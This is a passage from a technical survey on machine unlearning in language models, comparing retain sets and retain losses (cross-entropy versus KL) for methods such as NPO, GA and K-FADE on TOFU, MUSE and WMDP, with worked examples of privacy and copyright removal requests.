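The evidence on linked entities is less clear. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset around 20 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia for *OPT-OUT*. For each target, they chose ten other people whose pages were among the most viewed and linked to and from the target's page. Because of overlaps, this gave 144 neighbours instead of 200. They used GPT-4o to turn the pages into 15,651 forget pairs and 90,954 retain pairs, and added 50,000 general instructions to the training data.

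On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO alone reduced the retain score from 51.2 to 0 and the average over eight general benchmarks from 64.7 to 37.5. When retain cross-entropy on the neighbours and the instructions was added, the scores were 46.6 and 62.8. The forget score, which rises with forgetting, was 89.7 without the retain term and 82.6 with it. This is strong evidence for using a retain set, but it doesn't show how much the links contributed, because the neighbours, the instructions and the loss term were all added at once.

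Their selection rule also misses some obvious neighbours. As Bushipaka and colleagues point out, Varchi's page links to Florence but Florence's page doesn't link back, so a rule that requires links in both directions would leave the city out. Choi and colleagues' restriction to people would exclude it too.

Bushipaka and colleagues compared retain sets built from different kinds of neighbour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about 20 lesser-known people, then unlearned 98 of the questions. One retain set had 364 questions about directly linked entities, and another had 1,144 about people in the same profession. Both also included 293 general questions. The linked-entity set led to more forgetting, while the same-profession set preserved more utility on a common test set, both with GA plus cross-entropy and with NPO. With GA plus cross-entropy and the linked-entity set, utility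 was below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people, compared with 0.73 overall before unlearning.

The same-profession set was also much larger, so its advantage may come from its size rather than the kind of data in it. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that a retain set should mix both kinds. Their results with a balanced mixture only partly support this, because utility rose under NPO and a related preference method but not under GA with cross-entropy.

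Links can also be poor predictors of damage. *PrivUn* (2026) examined a network of people who had exchanged emails at Enron, the energy company. The details of the people outside the forget set with the most connections to it survived unlearning, and the model became more likely to reproduce those of one central person. In *GONE* (2026), a different unlearning method scored 0.882 for preserved knowledge with all the real neighbours and 0.894 when random, distant entities replaced 80% of them. With 400 test questions, this difference is well within sampling error.

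### Replacing Wikipedia text with neighbour data

Li and colleagues' memory-graph study is the most useful test for choosing between the two retain terms because it varies the retain data under both. They used GA with each term to make Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn famous people. The retain data was either Wikipedia text or neighbour questions, which the model itself wrote from paths through the graph that didn't pass through the target. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answers, averaged over eight people. The last column divides the fall in the forget score by the fall in the neighbour score.

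| | Forget score | Neighbour score | Forgetting per point of neighbour loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.678 | 0.690 | – |
| Cross-entropy, Wikipedia | 0.483 | 0.564 | 1.55 |
| Cross-entropy, neighbours | 0.486 | 0.584 | 1.81 |
| KL, Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.603 | 1.65 |
| KL, neighbours | 0.541 | 0.616 | 1.86 |
| GA with no retain term | 0.537 | 0.638 | 2.75 |

Using neighbour data recovered about 15% of the lost neighbour score with either term and barely reduced forgetting. The last column also shows a larger difference from changing the data than from changing the term. KL preserved more neighbour knowledge than cross-entropy but led to less forgetting. When both used neighbour data, their trade-offs between preserving neighbour knowledge and forgetting were almost the same.

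The bottom row is a reason not to rely too much on these numbers. GA alone forgot slightly more than GA with KL and did less damage to the neighbours. GA alone ran at a higher learning rate and for one more epoch, so shorter training can't explain its advantage. The KL penalty did help on general trivia, where accuracy was 0.329 with KL and neighbour data and 0.296 with GA alone. With eight people and no error bars, the gain from neighbour data is plausible but small.

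### Over-forgetting and broad retain sets

Most of these experiments test a few kinds of retained question. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) test many more in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They use SUITE, a dataset for detecting over-forgetting, their term for the loss of knowledge that nobody asked to remove. SUITE covers four topics, with 25 facts to forget in each: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

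SUITE sorts the retained knowledge for each topic into 16 tiers, from the most closely related to the least. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions. Separate groups test similar phrasing ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"), shared words (the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench) and general knowledge.

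Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a narrower dataset, adapted from *Unlearning That Lasts*, and then tested it on SUITE. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Retained questions | Original | GA + cross-entropy | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain questions used in training | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 |
| Same shuttle, other facts | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Close tiers (1–5) | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 |
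| Distant tiers (6–15) | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 |
| Same phrasing, other subjects | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| Shared words, other subjects | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 |

The NPO model became much better at the retain questions it was trained on but lost almost half of its accuracy on new questions from the close tiers. Testing it only on the training questions would have shown an improvement. Cross-entropy on a small retain set can cause this gap between trained and new questions.

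General knowledge was a poor warning sign for NPO. The model's general-knowledge score fell by one point, although it had lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle. The results agree only partly with the earlier finding on phrasing. GA with cross-entropy lost more of its accuracy on similarly phrased questions (83%) than on the close tiers (62%), but NPO lost less (28% and 42%), so subject mattered more than phrasing for NPO.

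Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE's own training set, which contains half of the questions from tiers 0 to 10, half of those on phrasing and shared words, and a third of the general questions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. With GA and cross-entropy, average retained accuracy rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model.

With NPO, broader data barely changed retained accuracy (40.8% to 39.8%), but the share of target facts that the model still revealed under at least one phrasing fell from 96% to 12%. Broader data therefore improved the trade-off for both methods, although each improved on a different measure.

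The new training set also contained more varied forget questions, including reversed ones that give the fact and ask for the event. This variety probably explains much of NPO's better forgetting. But reversed forget questions are unlikely to raise accuracy on unrelated subjects, so the broader retain set more likely caused the accuracy gain with GA and cross-entropy.

### How much retain data to use

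In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that shifts the model's attention away from the facts to be forgotten. They also tested the ordinary methods with a small retain set. They unlearned 100 question-answer pairs about five TOFU authors and gave each method that needed retained data an equal amount of it. All methods trained only small added modules.

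| | Overlap with forgotten answers | Overlap with neighbouring authors' answers | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GA + KL | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.68 on the neighbouring authors and about 0.83 on general knowledge. So under GA, cross-entropy on 100 retained pairs was enough to protect the neighbouring authors almost completely, while the KL penalty hardly helped. This fits the earlier rule of starting with cross-entropy when the two sets are of the same kind.

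The gap is suspiciously large, because the two terms should behave almost alike on memorized answers. A reversed KL penalty or a difference in averaging could explain it. Anyone who gets a similar result should check the KL code before concluding that the penalty doesn't work.

The retain term also brought back some forgotten material. Under GA, adding cross-entropy nearly doubled the overlap with the forgotten answers, but overlap counts ordinary words as well as facts. Tan and colleagues also measured how often forgotten tokens were still among the model's five most likely predictions. Under GA, this rose only from 2% to 3% with cross-entropy, so most of what came back was probably sentence structure. Under NPO, it rose from 3% to 7% with cross-entropy and to 10% with KL, so some forgotten answers became easier to recover, especially with KL.

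*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of retain-set size separately from the amount of training on retained data. It varied the number of WikiText examples from 25 to 500 but kept the total number of presentations equal, so the model with 25 examples saw each one 20 times as often as the model with 500. Accuracy on MMLU ranged from 52.85% to 56.56% and didn't fall steadily as the retain set shrank.

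This result comes from one method, RA², and one corpus, and RA² uses neither cross-entropy nor a KL penalty. It moves the model's internal representations of forget text towards those of nearby retained text. Its retain loss penalizes changes to the representations of retained text, so, like KL, it starts at zero and does not train the model to memorize the passages. With cross-entropy, repeating 25 passages hundreds of times would carry a much greater risk of memorization.

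Ordinary MMLU scores may also fail to show that there is too little retain data. Ling and colleagues tested another unlearned model that scored 56.4% on MMLU, but its score fell to 29.4% when they put a hazardous-knowledge question before each MMLU question. With RA², the scores were 56.6% and 43.0%. A few WikiText passages may be enough to preserve the ordinary score but far too few to preserve behaviour on inputs close to the forget set.

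The number of retained examples can also unintentionally change the length of training. Bushipaka and colleagues report that drawing one retained example per forget example, as TOFU does, produced little forgetting. With 98 forget questions, a batch size of 8 and four epochs, that is about 49 updates. Their alternative went through all 1,801 retained questions in each epoch and repeated the forget questions alongside them, which gives about 900 updates. When they ran one of the one-to-one experiments for 100 epochs, or about 1,225 updates, the model forgot well too. Their results are therefore a reason to count updates instead of epochs, but they don't justify avoiding one-to-one sampling.

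For a fixed budget, making the retain data more varied seems to help more than adding more of it. A developer who can't judge which examples matter could select them by their gradients. *GRACE* (2026) groups candidate examples and chooses a small subset whose gradients represent the whole set.

### When the retain set repeats the forget set

If the same passage appears in both sets, the two losses pull it in opposite directions. Suppose it makes up a share f of the forget examples and a share s of the retained ones, and that the code averages both losses per token. With cross-entropy as the retain term, the net push on the passage is proportional to

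```
λ · s − W · f
```

where a positive value makes the passage more likely. W is 1 for GA and falls during training for NPO. With λ = 1, a fact that appears in 1 of 100 forget examples and 20 of 1,000 retained ones gets pushed up twice as hard as down, from the first update.

A single duplicate can stop NPO. If one of the 1,000 retained examples repeats the passage, the forget and retain terms balance when W has fallen to 0.1. At β = 0.1, the average token in a ten-token answer has by then lost about 95% of its original probability, so the model has forgotten the answer. In a 100-token passage, the average token has lost only about 25%. If the model had memorized that passage, it can probably still recite it.

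The KL penalty behaves almost the same way on memorized duplicates. It can also restore a fact that the retained text never states, as in the three-token example, so removing every mention of the fact from the retain set isn't enough.

Neighbour data are the most likely to overlap with the forget data. Choi and colleagues require each neighbour's page to mention the target, so turning every paragraph of that page into questions will produce some about the target unless someone filters them out. Peleg and colleagues warn that automatically built knowledge graphs can also leak forget facts into the retain set. Li and colleagues exclude paths through the target, but this prevents only direct overlap, since a question can describe a person without naming them.

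A reasonable screening has five steps:

1. **Search for names.** Include nicknames, former names, initials, usernames and common misspellings.
2. **Search for combinations.** A town or an employer alone is harmless, but the two together with a date may identify the person. Look for passages that contain two or more details from the same forget fact.
3. **Find copied text.** Flag any passage that shares a long run of words with the forget set, for example ten or more.
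4. **Rank by meaning.** A sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, can find paraphrases. Review the closest matches by hand instead of deleting them automatically.
5. **Check the original model's predictions.** If the retain term is KL, run the original model over the retained passages and flag any position where it gives a forget answer a probability above, say, 10%. Drop these passages or leave those positions out of the loss.

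Automatic deletion in the fourth step would remove some of the best retain data. Many embedding models give "When was Ilse born?" and "When was Karl born?" similar embeddings, although the questions ask for different facts. For *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) had to train an embedding model specifically to distinguish such near misses from true paraphrases. Their method refuses questions that match a removal request, without changing the language model's weights, but screening a retain set involves the same difficulty.

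A retain question can share an answer with the forget set without counting as overlap in this sense. If the model must forget that a bookseller lived in Paris, questions about Paris belong in the retain set, because only the connection between the two must be forgotten. Bushipaka and colleagues test for this with three simple questions about each answer in the forget set. They also concede that the line between forget and retain data may be unclear in practice, especially when two people share a history. If a fact about one person can't be stated without revealing a fact about the other, someone has to decide before training which one has priority.

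### A retain set for one person's request

Suppose Ilse Brandt, a fictional cellist, asks a developer to remove her home address and information about a lawsuit and an illness from a chat model. She doesn't mind if the model keeps information about her recordings. The developer doesn't have the pretraining data.

The developer starts with the scope of the request. Brandt wants only certain details removed, so questions about her public career belong in the retain set. If she had asked for everything to be removed, those questions would be in the forget set. The developer writes down 12 facts to forget and phrases each one in five ways, including reversed questions, which gives 60 question-answer pairs.

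The developer next assembles about 1,500 candidate questions for the retain set, asks the original model all of them, and keeps only those it answers correctly. Cross-entropy on answers the model doesn't know would teach it something new, and a KL penalty would preserve its wrong answers. Questions about invented people can't replace questions about real people, because cross-entropy would train the model to state false facts about the invented ones.

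A short pilot helps the developer choose from this pool. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, runs 20 NPO updates on it without a retain term, and measures how much the loss on each retained question rises. The questions with the largest rises are the best candidates. This takes less work than guessing from links, and the Enron results show that links can be misleading. The retain data should also include some randomly chosen questions, because damage may spread later in training.

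A possible final set has 600 pairs:

| Part | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Her public career | Which works has Ilse Brandt recorded? | 40 |
| Same phrasing, other people | Where is the British prime minister's official home? | 150 |
| Linked places and organizations | Which river runs through Graz? | 120 |
| Same domain | Which cello suites did Pablo Casals make famous? | 80 |
| Shared words | When did Willy Brandt become chancellor? | 50 |
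| General requests, answered by the original model | How do I write a letter of complaint? | 160 |

The studies don't settle these proportions. Phrasing gets the largest share of the neighbour data because the forget set consists of short questions. The neighbour data excludes Brandt's family and her opponent in the lawsuit because collecting details about them would create a new privacy problem, and text about them is the most likely to repeat her story.

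After screening, the developer holds out a fifth of the set for testing, splitting by subject rather than by question, so if Graz is in the test set, no question about Graz stays in training. This leaves 480 pairs for training. With 8 forget pairs and 8 retained pairs in each update, one pass over the retained data takes 60 updates and shows the model each forget pair eight times. Several checkpoints from that pass are worth saving.

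The KL penalty is the natural first choice because this set substitutes for training data that the developer doesn't have. Cross-entropy is worth trying in a second run because the answers are verified and most of the set has the same format as the forget set. For the 160 general requests, the developer can sample answers from the original model and discard any that mention Brandt.

The retain set also needs screening again before anyone reuses it. In Choi and colleagues' data, many people were neighbours of more than one target, and someone in the retain set for one unlearning request may well make the next one.

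## Reusing a recipe across privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

A developer who has tuned an unlearning recipe for one person's records may next have to remove a publisher's articles, or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Experiments on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP suggest that some parts of the recipe carry over to a new forget set, such as the need for a retain term and the rough number of updates, but that the retain weight does not.

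### How the settings differ

| | TOFU, 10% | MUSE, news | MUSE, books | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the forget knowledge | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Original model fine-tuned on the retain set | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forget set | 400 pairs | 0.8 million tokens | 1.1 million tokens | Documents on hazardous subjects |
| Retain set | 3,600 pairs | 1.6 million tokens | 0.5 million tokens | Chosen by the developer, often WikiText |
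| Standard of success | Retrained model | Retrained model | Retrained model | Question accuracy near 25% |

Fine-tuning on both sets affects how the retain term balances against the forget loss. Suppose the original model gives a typical token of a memorized answer a probability of 0.95. The absolute values in GA's logit gradient then sum to 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1. For a typical token in a scientific paper the model hasn't memorized, the probability might be 0.08, which gives a sum of 1.84. Retain cross-entropy grows in the same way when the retain set changes from memorized answers to WikiText, so the two losses stay roughly in proportion at a single position.

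The gradient of the KL penalty is p − p0, so it depends on how much probability the model has moved on the retained text, not on the size of the forget gradient. At λ = 1, the penalty matches a forget gradient of 0.1 once the model has moved 5% of the probability at a position. It would match 1.84 only after the model had moved 92%, and by then the model would have collapsed. Real gradients are averages over many positions and partly cancel, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect. But a KL weight tuned on TOFU is likely to be too small for WMDP.

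A corpus from pretraining also contains some text that the model knows well and some that it barely knows. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) created this mix in *Simplicity Prevails* by fine-tuning a model on TOFU's retain set and half of its 5% forget set. They then unlearned both halves with NPO and retain cross-entropy. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half that the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half that it had learned. NPO pushes each text down relative to its probability under the original model, so it also pushes down text that needed no unlearning. Changing λ can't correct this, because λ doesn't distinguish between forget examples.

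Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the original model from the forget loss and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer, |y|:

```
L_SimNPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + π_θ(y|x)^(β/|y|) ) ]
```

It scored 0.70 on both halves and also preserved more utility, 0.57 against 0.49.

The relative sizes of the forget and retain sets determine how often training repeats the retained text. If every update uses equal amounts of forget and retain data, ten passes over the forget set use each retained example about once on TOFU, 5 times on MUSE's news data and 22 times on its books data. A cross-entropy term that gives the model little opportunity to memorize retained text on TOFU could therefore cause it to memorize a small retain set for a series of books.

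The goal changes too. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, distinguish approximate retraining from output suppression. Approximate retraining aims for the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Output suppression aims to make certain outputs unlikely while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They write it as

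```
maximize   L_F(θ) − γ · E[ KL( original model ‖ current model ) ]
```

where L_F rises as the forget outputs become less likely, the average is over the retain set, and γ does the work of the retain weight. Under this definition, the KL penalty measures the side effect that the developer wants to avoid. For approximate retraining, the earlier argument for cross-entropy still applies.

Copyright adds another distinction between wording and knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from TOFU in which NPO cut the probability of a stored answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied correctly, in a shorter sentence, that the fictitious author writes in English. They found that probability taken from the stored answer tends to move to close paraphrases. A publisher who objects to word-for-word copying might accept this result, but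 someone whose private details survive in other words would not, nor would a developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge. A retain weight chosen with a copying test can therefore be too large for removing private or hazardous information.

### Settings that researchers kept or retuned

Fan et al. and Li et al. ran NPO on all three benchmarks. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) also tested it on TOFU and WMDP. The table lists the NPO settings, where "CE" means cross-entropy on retained data.

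| Benchmark | Source | Retain term and weight | Retain data | Peak learning rate | Choice of final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fan and colleagues | CE, 0.5 to 1.5 | Other TOFU authors | 10^-5 | Best model in a grid search |
| TOFU | Li and colleagues | CE, 1, 2 or 5 | Other TOFU authors | 10^-5 | Harmonic mean of forgetting and utility |
| TOFU | Yang and colleagues | CE, 0.2 to 0.5 | Other TOFU authors | 10^-5 | Five epochs |
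| MUSE | Fan and colleagues | CE, MUSE's own setting | MUSE's retain set | 10^-5 | Best epoch |
| MUSE | Li and colleagues | CE, 1, 2 or 5 | MUSE's retain set | 10^-5 | Harmonic mean, ten checkpoints |
| WMDP | Fan and colleagues | CE, fixed at 5 | Unrelated text | 2.5 to 5 × 10^-6 | Grid search, 125 updates |
| WMDP | Li and colleagues | CE, 1, 2 or 5 | A separately built set | 4 × 10^-6 | Harmonic mean, 125 updates |
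| WMDP | Yang and colleagues | None | None | 4 × 10^-6 | 125 updates |

No paper in the table uses the same retain weight in all three settings. Fan and colleagues moved from a range around 1 on TOFU to 5 on WMDP. Their own method needed a much larger change, at least a twentyfold increase, from between 0.05 and 0.25 on TOFU and MUSE to 5 on WMDP. Li and colleagues searched the same three values everywhere, but the best value could still differ between benchmarks. Entesari and colleagues kept λ = 1 for their baselines on both TOFU and MUSE, but that doesn't show that 1 was a good weight for either.

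Retain weights differ even among three papers that all used NPO with retain cross-entropy on TOFU. The range in *Simplicity Prevails* shares only the value 0.5 with the one Yang and colleagues searched, and the lowest value Li and colleagues tried was 1. The three groups trained different models with different batch sizes, and their code may average the losses differently. Any of these differences can change the effect of a given λ, so a weight copied from another paper may need retuning even on the same benchmark.

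The number of updates changed little between TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Ten epochs on TOFU's 10% forget set at a batch size of 32 take 125 updates, the same number that all three papers used for WMDP. Ten epochs on MUSE's news corpus take about 120 updates at that batch size. The learning rate was the same for TOFU and MUSE but lower by at least half for WMDP.

The learning-rate schedule matters as much as the peak. With AdamW, the sum of the learning rates over all updates is a rough guide to how far each parameter can move. On TOFU, Li and colleagues raised the rate during the first epoch and then lowered it steadily, so the sum is about 6 × 10^-4. On MUSE's news data they kept the rate constant, which doubles the sum to 1.2 × 10^-3. On WMDP, with the rising and then falling rate that Yang and colleagues describe, the sum is only 2.5 × 10^-4. A KL penalty acts only after the model has drifted,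 so copying the penalty's weight and the peak rate but changing the schedule may give a very different amount of protection.

The rule for choosing a model doesn't transfer automatically either. On TOFU, Li and colleagues' forgetting score keeps rising past the retrained model's score. For the 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the retrained model scored 0.58 and one of their own methods scored 0.59. When utility is equal, choosing the highest score therefore favours models that go past the retrained one. On WMDP, accuracy below 25% isn't further forgetting, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still have information about which answer is right.

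### Results on WMDP

These results are all percentages of correct answers from Zephyr-7B-beta, an instruction-tuned chat model. Before unlearning, it scored 64% to 65% on biosecurity, 39% to 45% on cybersecurity and 58% to 59% on MMLU, depending on the paper. RMU, the method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, alters the model's internal activations. K-FADE is McKinney and colleagues' method.

| Source | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
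|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GA, no retain term | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Li and colleagues | GA + cross-entropy | 27 | 28 | 43 |
| Yang and colleagues | NPO, no retain term | 52.6 | 46.2 | 56.1 |
| Li and colleagues | NPO + cross-entropy | 27 | 30 | 44 |
| Fan and colleagues | NPO + cross-entropy | 26 | – | 44 |
| Fan and colleagues | SimNPO + cross-entropy | 26 | – | 48 |
| McKinney and colleagues | RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 |
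| McKinney and colleagues | K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 |

Yang and colleagues describe their runs as using "forget-only regularization", which most plausibly means that they left out the retain term. Their RMU result supports this reading, because the MMLU score after unlearning was only 31.9% in their experiment but at least 55% in the other three papers. We would expect such a drop if they had removed RMU's retain loss too.

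The two GA rows are the best evidence here that a retain term helps with hazardous knowledge. Both runs used the same model, learning rate, batch size and number of updates. GA alone reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. With retain cross-entropy, the model kept about 55% of its original margin above chance on MMLU and still scored close to chance on the hazardous questions. The comparison spans two papers, so some of the difference may have other causes, but it is too large for sampling error to explain.

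The NPO rows are harder to compare. Without a retain term, NPO lowered the MMLU score only slightly, but it left most of the biosecurity knowledge in place, and the model's cybersecurity score was higher than before unlearning. In the other two papers, which used a retain term, NPO removed much more hazardous knowledge. A retain term shouldn't cause this much extra forgetting, so the runs must also differ in tuning or implementation. Yang and colleagues point out that NPO was ineffective on WMDP although it had scored well on TOFU's forget quality.

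When researchers did get NPO to forget, MMLU accuracy fell to similar levels. *Simplicity Prevails* and Li and colleagues both report 44%, and *GRU* reports 47.2% for its NPO baseline. NPO's advantage over GA on TOFU also disappeared on WMDP. On TOFU's 10% task with an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues measured a utility of 0.70 for NPO and 0.55 for GA, both with retain cross-entropy, compared with 0.73 before unlearning. On WMDP, the two methods were one point apart on MMLU, a much smaller difference than someone choosing a forget loss from the TOFU results would have expected.

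Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU preserves more because it trains only three layers, while NPO changes the whole model. K-FADE also trains only a few layers. Neither result isolates the effect of this restriction, because both methods differ from NPO in other ways. A developer could easily test it by freezing most of the layers and running NPO with the same retain term. If that recovered several points on MMLU, it would take less compute than another sweep over λ.

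### Building the KL penalty into the update

K-FADE is neither GA nor NPO with an added term, but its handling of KL is relevant to both. Although the KL penalty has no gradient at the original model, it does have curvature there. For a small change δ in the weights, McKinney and colleagues approximate the divergence on the retain set by

```
KL(original ‖ changed)  ≈  ½ · δᵀ G δ
```

where the matrix G records how strongly each direction of change affects the model's predictions on retained text. They then divide out that sensitivity before taking a step:

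```
δ = η · (G + ρI)^-1 · g
```

Here g is the gradient of the forget score L_F, η sets the step size, and ρ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable.

Suppose two weights both have a forget gradient of 1, but the first has a curvature of 100 on the retain set and the second a curvature of 1. An ordinary step changes both by the same amount. If each moves 1 unit, the forget score improves by 2, to first order, and the approximate KL is ½ × (100 + 1) = 50.5. With the correction, the first weight moves only a hundredth as far as the second. To improve the forget score by the same 2, the second weight has to move 1.98 units and the first about 0.02. The approximate KL is then 2.0, about one twenty-fifth of its value under the ordinary step.

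The exact G is far too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs has about 59 million weights, so its part of G would have 3.4 × 10^15 entries. McKinney and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces that part with two smaller matrices that have about 222 million entries in total.

This approach also bases each update on much more retain data than ordinary training, which estimates the retain gradient from a batch of perhaps 16 passages. For the biosecurity corpus, McKinney and colleagues estimated G before every step from 4,000 WikiText passages of 512 tokens each, about 2 million tokens in total. They needed only four steps on each of the two hazardous corpora.

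The method reduces the need to tune a retain weight, but the recipe still differed between benchmarks. For TOFU, McKinney and colleagues used one step and cross-entropy as the forget loss. For WMDP, they used eight steps, a loss that compares the correct token's logit with all the others, and a small group of layers. They also used different step sizes for the biosecurity and cybersecurity corpora.

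### Retain data for hazardous knowledge

On WMDP, the developer has to decide what the model should keep. Using WikiText as retain data protects general language and broad knowledge, but unlearning is most likely to damage knowledge of legitimate science and engineering close to the forget set.

McKinney and colleagues measured K-FADE's side effects by comparing the original and unlearned models on answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions that K-FADE had not used. The average KL per token was 0.029 for K-FADE, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM, a method whose loss includes a KL penalty. All three scored within a point of one another on MMLU, so KL, the same measure used in the penalty, distinguished the methods better than this broad exam did.

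The largest changes were on legitimate subjects. K-FADE and RMU both made the model write gibberish on a narrow range of topics, including in response to texts that mentioned viruses or computer security. K-FADE did the most damage in cell biology, virology and genetics, probably because its forget set consisted of virology papers. ELM preserved the model's output on these topics more often, but it made the model respond to simple C programs with unrelated text.

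One remedy is to add harmless text from the same field. For cybersecurity, McKinney and colleagues combined 4,000 WikiText passages with 4,000 from WMDP's retain corpus for that subject. The earlier argument for neighbour data is the same, but it concerns a person instead of a field. They didn't run the same method without the cybersecurity passages, so we don't know how much those passages help.

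For hazardous subjects, separating the forget set from the retain set takes a specialist's judgement. General microbiology belongs in the retain set and some laboratory details belong in the forget set, but a single paper may contain both. Keyword screening would remove nearly all the useful neighbour data, because harmless and hazardous papers share most of their vocabulary. Duplicate screening still applies, but a reviewer trained in the field should decide the borderline passages before anyone tunes λ.

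*SHRED* reports weak overlap between WMDP's forget corpus and the answers to its test questions. If the documents rarely contain those answers, a method can make the documents much less likely without removing the tested knowledge. A developer who responds by unlearning more aggressively will do more collateral damage, and will then want a larger retain weight. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found the supplied corpora hard to use with methods other than RMU and switched to question-answer data mixed with WikiText. That format is closer to TOFU's, so the earlier advice about retaining similarly phrased questions applies here too.

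Wikidata, a database of simple facts, is another possible source of retain data. A 2026 study of unlearning in multi-turn conversations used it with both cross-entropy and a KL penalty. Short factual statements are easier to screen than encyclopedia articles, but they do less to preserve the model's ability to write long explanations.

In papers on WMDP, "retain set" can refer to test data. Yang and colleagues, for example, use the term for MMLU, their test of general knowledge. A developer who therefore trained on MMLU questions could no longer use MMLU as that test, because cross-entropy training could raise the score by teaching the model the answers.

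### Which choices carry over

A retain term is worth including in all three settings, because gradient ascent without one destroyed general ability on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. There is much less evidence for choosing between cross-entropy and KL outside TOFU and MUSE, because no two WMDP runs in the table differ only in that choice. The earlier rule still favors KL for a first run, since WikiText is a substitute for training data that the developer doesn't have. K-FADE's good results give some support to a KL constraint, although its unusual optimizer may explain most of them.

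The retain weight should be treated as unknown whenever the setting changes. Even the weight of 5 that *Simplicity Prevails* used on WMDP is weak guidance, because Fan and colleagues fixed it instead of searching for it, and MMLU still fell by 15 points. A higher weight might work better, or the remaining damage might come from text that the retain set didn't cover, and this single result can't distinguish the two explanations.

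Each setting needs its own retain data. TOFU's invented authors can't protect a model's knowledge of genetics, and a news archive can't protect its ability to write code. It is still sensible in every setting to combine text closely related to the forget data, broad text and ordinary requests, but the proportions are a guess until someone measures which abilities the forget loss damages.

Repeating the whole search for each request is expensive, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) addresses this cost of repeated tuning. McKinney and colleagues offer a partial solution when the request stays the same but the model changes. They store the difference between the unlearned and original weights, then add it to a later version of the model:

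```
θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + ( θ_unlearned − θ_original )
```

Fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, and adding the stored difference often restored it, more reliably for K-FADE than for the other methods tested. Reusing the difference saves work when a developer updates a model or lets customers fine-tune it. It can't help with a new forget set, since it covers only the old request.

### One recipe, two moves

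Suppose a company has removed 20 customers' records from a support model. It used 400 question-answer pairs with answers averaging 50 tokens, NPO with β = 0.1, and cross-entropy on other customers' records. The best run had λ = 2, a peak learning rate of 10^-5 and 125 updates. A publisher now asks the company to remove 0.8 million tokens of news from another model, which the company fine-tuned on those articles and on 1.6 million tokens of other news.

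Cross-entropy remains a reasonable first choice, because the retained articles are a real sample of the fine-tuning data and the publisher's main concern is copying. The length of the text needs attention before λ does. With the published form of NPO, the weight W on each forget example depends on the probability of the whole passage:

| Average token keeps | W, 50-token answer, β = 0.1 | W, 2,048-token passage, β = 0.1 |
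|---|---|---|
| 99% of its probability | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 98% | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.74 | Almost 0 |

With long passages, NPO's updates would shrink to nearly nothing while the model could still recite the articles. Fan and colleagues saw a milder effect of length on TOFU, where NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. The longer answers scored higher because each update lowers the probability of a long answer by more. Greater length can thus speed up forgetting at first but later stop it too early.

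The company can cut the articles into shorter passages, lower β, or do both. In the first recipe, β times the passage length was 5. Keeping that product the same for 256-token passages gives a β of about 0.02. The company should also repeat the earlier checks on how its code normalizes the losses.

Next, it measures the two gradients again. Suppose that in the first project the forget gradient was 2.0 units long and the retain gradient 1.0, so the balancing weight was 2, and the best λ was also 2. If the lengths on the news corpus are 0.9 and 1.5, the balancing weight is 0.6. The new sweep should then be centred on a λ of 0.6, the new balancing weight, rather than on the old λ of 2. This assumes only that a similar balance is a sensible place to start, and the sweep may show otherwise.

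Each retained article will now appear about five times in ten epochs. In the customer-records case, each retained example would appear roughly once if the retain set had TOFU's proportions. The company therefore holds some retained articles out of training and tracks the loss on them. If the loss falls on the training articles but rises on the held-out ones, the model is memorizing the training articles, and the company should add more articles or try KL. It should also save several checkpoints within the first epoch.

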